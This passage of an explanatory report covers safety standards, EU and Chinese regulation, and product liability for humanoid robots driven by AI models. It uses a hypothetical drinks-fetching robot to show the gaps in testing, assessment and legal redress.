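| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from a robot moving around the site |
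| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, such as household helpers | Industrial sites |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that have to balance |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Homes and public places |

The drinks robot would come under ISO 13482, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A humanoid in a warehouse has no standard of its own yet, and ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap, according to ISO's proposal for it. In June 2026 the responsible committee was reviewing the draft (stage 30.20). ISO's national members must then vote on it before it can be published. A second part, on installing these robots in a workplace, will follow.

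Even when finished, the standard will cover humanoids only in industrial environments, which ISO defines as workplaces that the public can't freely enter. It therefore wouldn't cover the robot that kicked a boy at a botanical garden, or a humanoid in a living room, for which ISO refers makers to ISO 13482. The draft also excludes dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal.

Standards of this kind work best when engineers can list a machine's hazards and say what each protective device must do. An engineer can specify how quickly a brake must act, test it and estimate how often it will fail, but nobody can do this for a VLA's judgement about which bottle contains juice. The robot standards don't specify how many unfamiliar kitchens a maker has to test, how varied the training data must be, or how much evidence a retrained model needs. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday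 Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that key safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies concentrated on physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards.

Some newer standards that measure performance could easily be mistaken for safety standards. The first international standard for legged robots, published in 2026, includes tests of how well they handle stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to CCTV's *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (2026). Good balance makes a fall less likely, but the tests don't show what happens to a person when the robot falls.

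### China's first humanoid standards

China has approved six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements: an overall framework, perception, planning, movement and handling objects. The sixth describes a shared simulator for testing. The standards on movement and handling are recommendations (金融界, *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施*, 2026), so the law doesn't by itself require makers to meet them.

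Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Ability | Figure |
|---|---|
| Walking speed near people | At most 0.5 m/s (advised) |
| Walking speed on a flat floor with no load | The robot's stable top speed must reach 1 m/s |
| Grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% success |
| Grasping objects that bend or break easily | At least 85% success |
| Extracting and combining information | At least 95% accuracy |
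| Updating the robot's measurements of its own body | At least 200 times a second |

E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing centre that led the drafting of the movement standard, told the newspaper that these figures are minimums. They should help buyers, who could not compare companies' published numbers because each company measured its robots differently.

A robot can meet a minimum performance requirement without being safe. One that grasps delicate objects 85% of the time fails with three glasses in every 20, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between missing a glass and crushing it in front of a child.

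The speed recommendation bears directly on safety, because a 60 kg humanoid walking at 0.5 m/s has only 7.5 joules of kinetic energy. A fall would release far more, however slowly the robot was walking. The recommendation also covers only walking speed, so a robot could kick somebody while standing still without exceeding it.

None of the reported figures is a harm rate, which would have been hard to set because nobody knows how often humanoids injure people. More safety standards may follow. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a draft government plan calls for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety governance.

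Another new Chinese standard requires each humanoid to keep the same identity number from manufacture to scrapping. Yu Xiumin, a vice president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, explained in Economic Information Daily's *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (2026) that responsibility after an accident is unclear, so the parties can easily blame each other. The number helps investigators trace the robot and its history, but it doesn't establish whether the maker, the owner or the company that updated the software should pay.

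### What a maker must show before selling a robot in the EU

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, there is no transition period in which makers can choose between the two. Makers have to show that a machine meets the regulation's health and safety requirements before they sell it. They do this themselves for most machines, but some listed types need an outside assessment.

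One of the listed types is a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" that performs a safety function. An example might be a camera system that learns to detect people and stops the robot when they come close. It is unclear whether the wording covers a model that stops learning before it is sold, as most robot models do.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was due to add its own rules for high-risk AI in machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, instead requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and will cover risk management, training data, technical documents, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The change spares manufacturers from having to follow two overlapping procedures.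 But robots could be sold under the Machinery Regulation for about 18 months before the AI requirements apply, though its general health and safety requirements will apply in the meantime. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect of the AI requirements will depend on what the Commission writes.

The amendment also narrows which AI counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience or automation has no safety function. The drinks robot's person detector clearly qualifies. Its VLA's purpose is to fetch drinks, but it could qualify under the second test because a wrong choice might poison someone.

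The VLA is high-risk only if it qualifies as a safety component and the robot belongs to one of the types for which the Machinery Regulation provides outside assessment, according to a UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). The memorandum covers these rules because they apply in Northern Ireland. The government expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present.

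A maker could therefore protect people with weak motors and simple distance sensors, and sell the robot without any outside body examining its VLA. This is reasonable for collisions, since the limits hold whatever the VLA commands. It makes less sense for the wrong drink, which no force limit or distance sensor can prevent. The general requirements would still oblige the maker to deal with that danger, but the maker might be the only one to check that it had done so.

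### Who pays for an injury in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects in their products, even if they weren't careless. It covers software and AI as well as hardware, and applies to products that go on sale after 8 December 2026. A correction changed the date from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

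Suppose the drinks robot brings someone cleaning fluid. The injured person has to prove that the robot was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. Proving the defect could be very hard, because the owner can't inspect a VLA. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and, where appropriate, to present it in an understandable form. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the robot was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both. The maker then has to show otherwise.

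The maker may argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the robot went on sale. This defence would be weak if more trials with ordinary bottles would have revealed the problem, and stronger if no known test could have found it. The outcome could also depend on the country, since Germany allows this defence for most products and Finland excludes it.

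Each member state must pass its own law to implement the directive by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August. Twelve more had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person may have to rely on older law for a while, because one private party generally can't sue another directly under a directive.

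Disclosure means that a safety case can also be used as evidence in court. A company that recorded the danger of look-alike bottles could use the document to defend itself if it had tested for the danger properly, but the injured person could use it against the company if it had done nothing. Some companies may respond by writing down fewer doubts, which would make the safety case less honest and harder to review. That would also be legally risky, because a court might hold the omission of an obvious danger against the company.

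### Workplace rules, recalls and lawsuits in the United States

The United States has no single equivalent of the Machinery Regulation, so a person's protection depends on where the robot is. In a warehouse, the employer has a general legal duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. Federal workplace law has no specific rules for robots, but industry standards help establish which hazards employers should recognise. One set of standards covers industrial mobile robots. Its third part, from 2026, describes what companies must do to operate these robots safely, according to the American National Standards Institute.

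An injured warehouse worker normally claims on the employer's workers' compensation insurance, which pays without proof that anyone was at fault. In return, the worker generally can't sue the employer, but can still sue the robot's maker.

Most of the pressure on a home robot's maker comes after the sale. If the company learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it has to report it to the federal consumer product regulator, and a recall may follow. Driverless cars face federal recalls too, but they also need state permission in California, so the state could bar Waymo from its freeways before anyone got hurt. A household robot needs no comparable permit, so its maker could keep selling it until a regulator or a court intervened.

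The injured owner can also sue under state law. In most states, they don't have to prove that the maker was careless if the product was defective. But to show that a design is defective, they often have to show that a safer one was practical. An expert might point to a missing guard on a programmed robot, but for a VLA may have to show that different training data or an added monitor would have prevented the accident. Showing this could require access to the model and months of tests.

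A person with a permanent injury may find a lawyer willing to pay for that work in return for a share of the award. Someone with a burn that cost $3,000 to treat probably won't, so makers may learn little about such injuries from lawsuits. Many lawsuits also end in private settlements whose terms can keep the test records confidential, so other owners of the same robot may never learn what went wrong.
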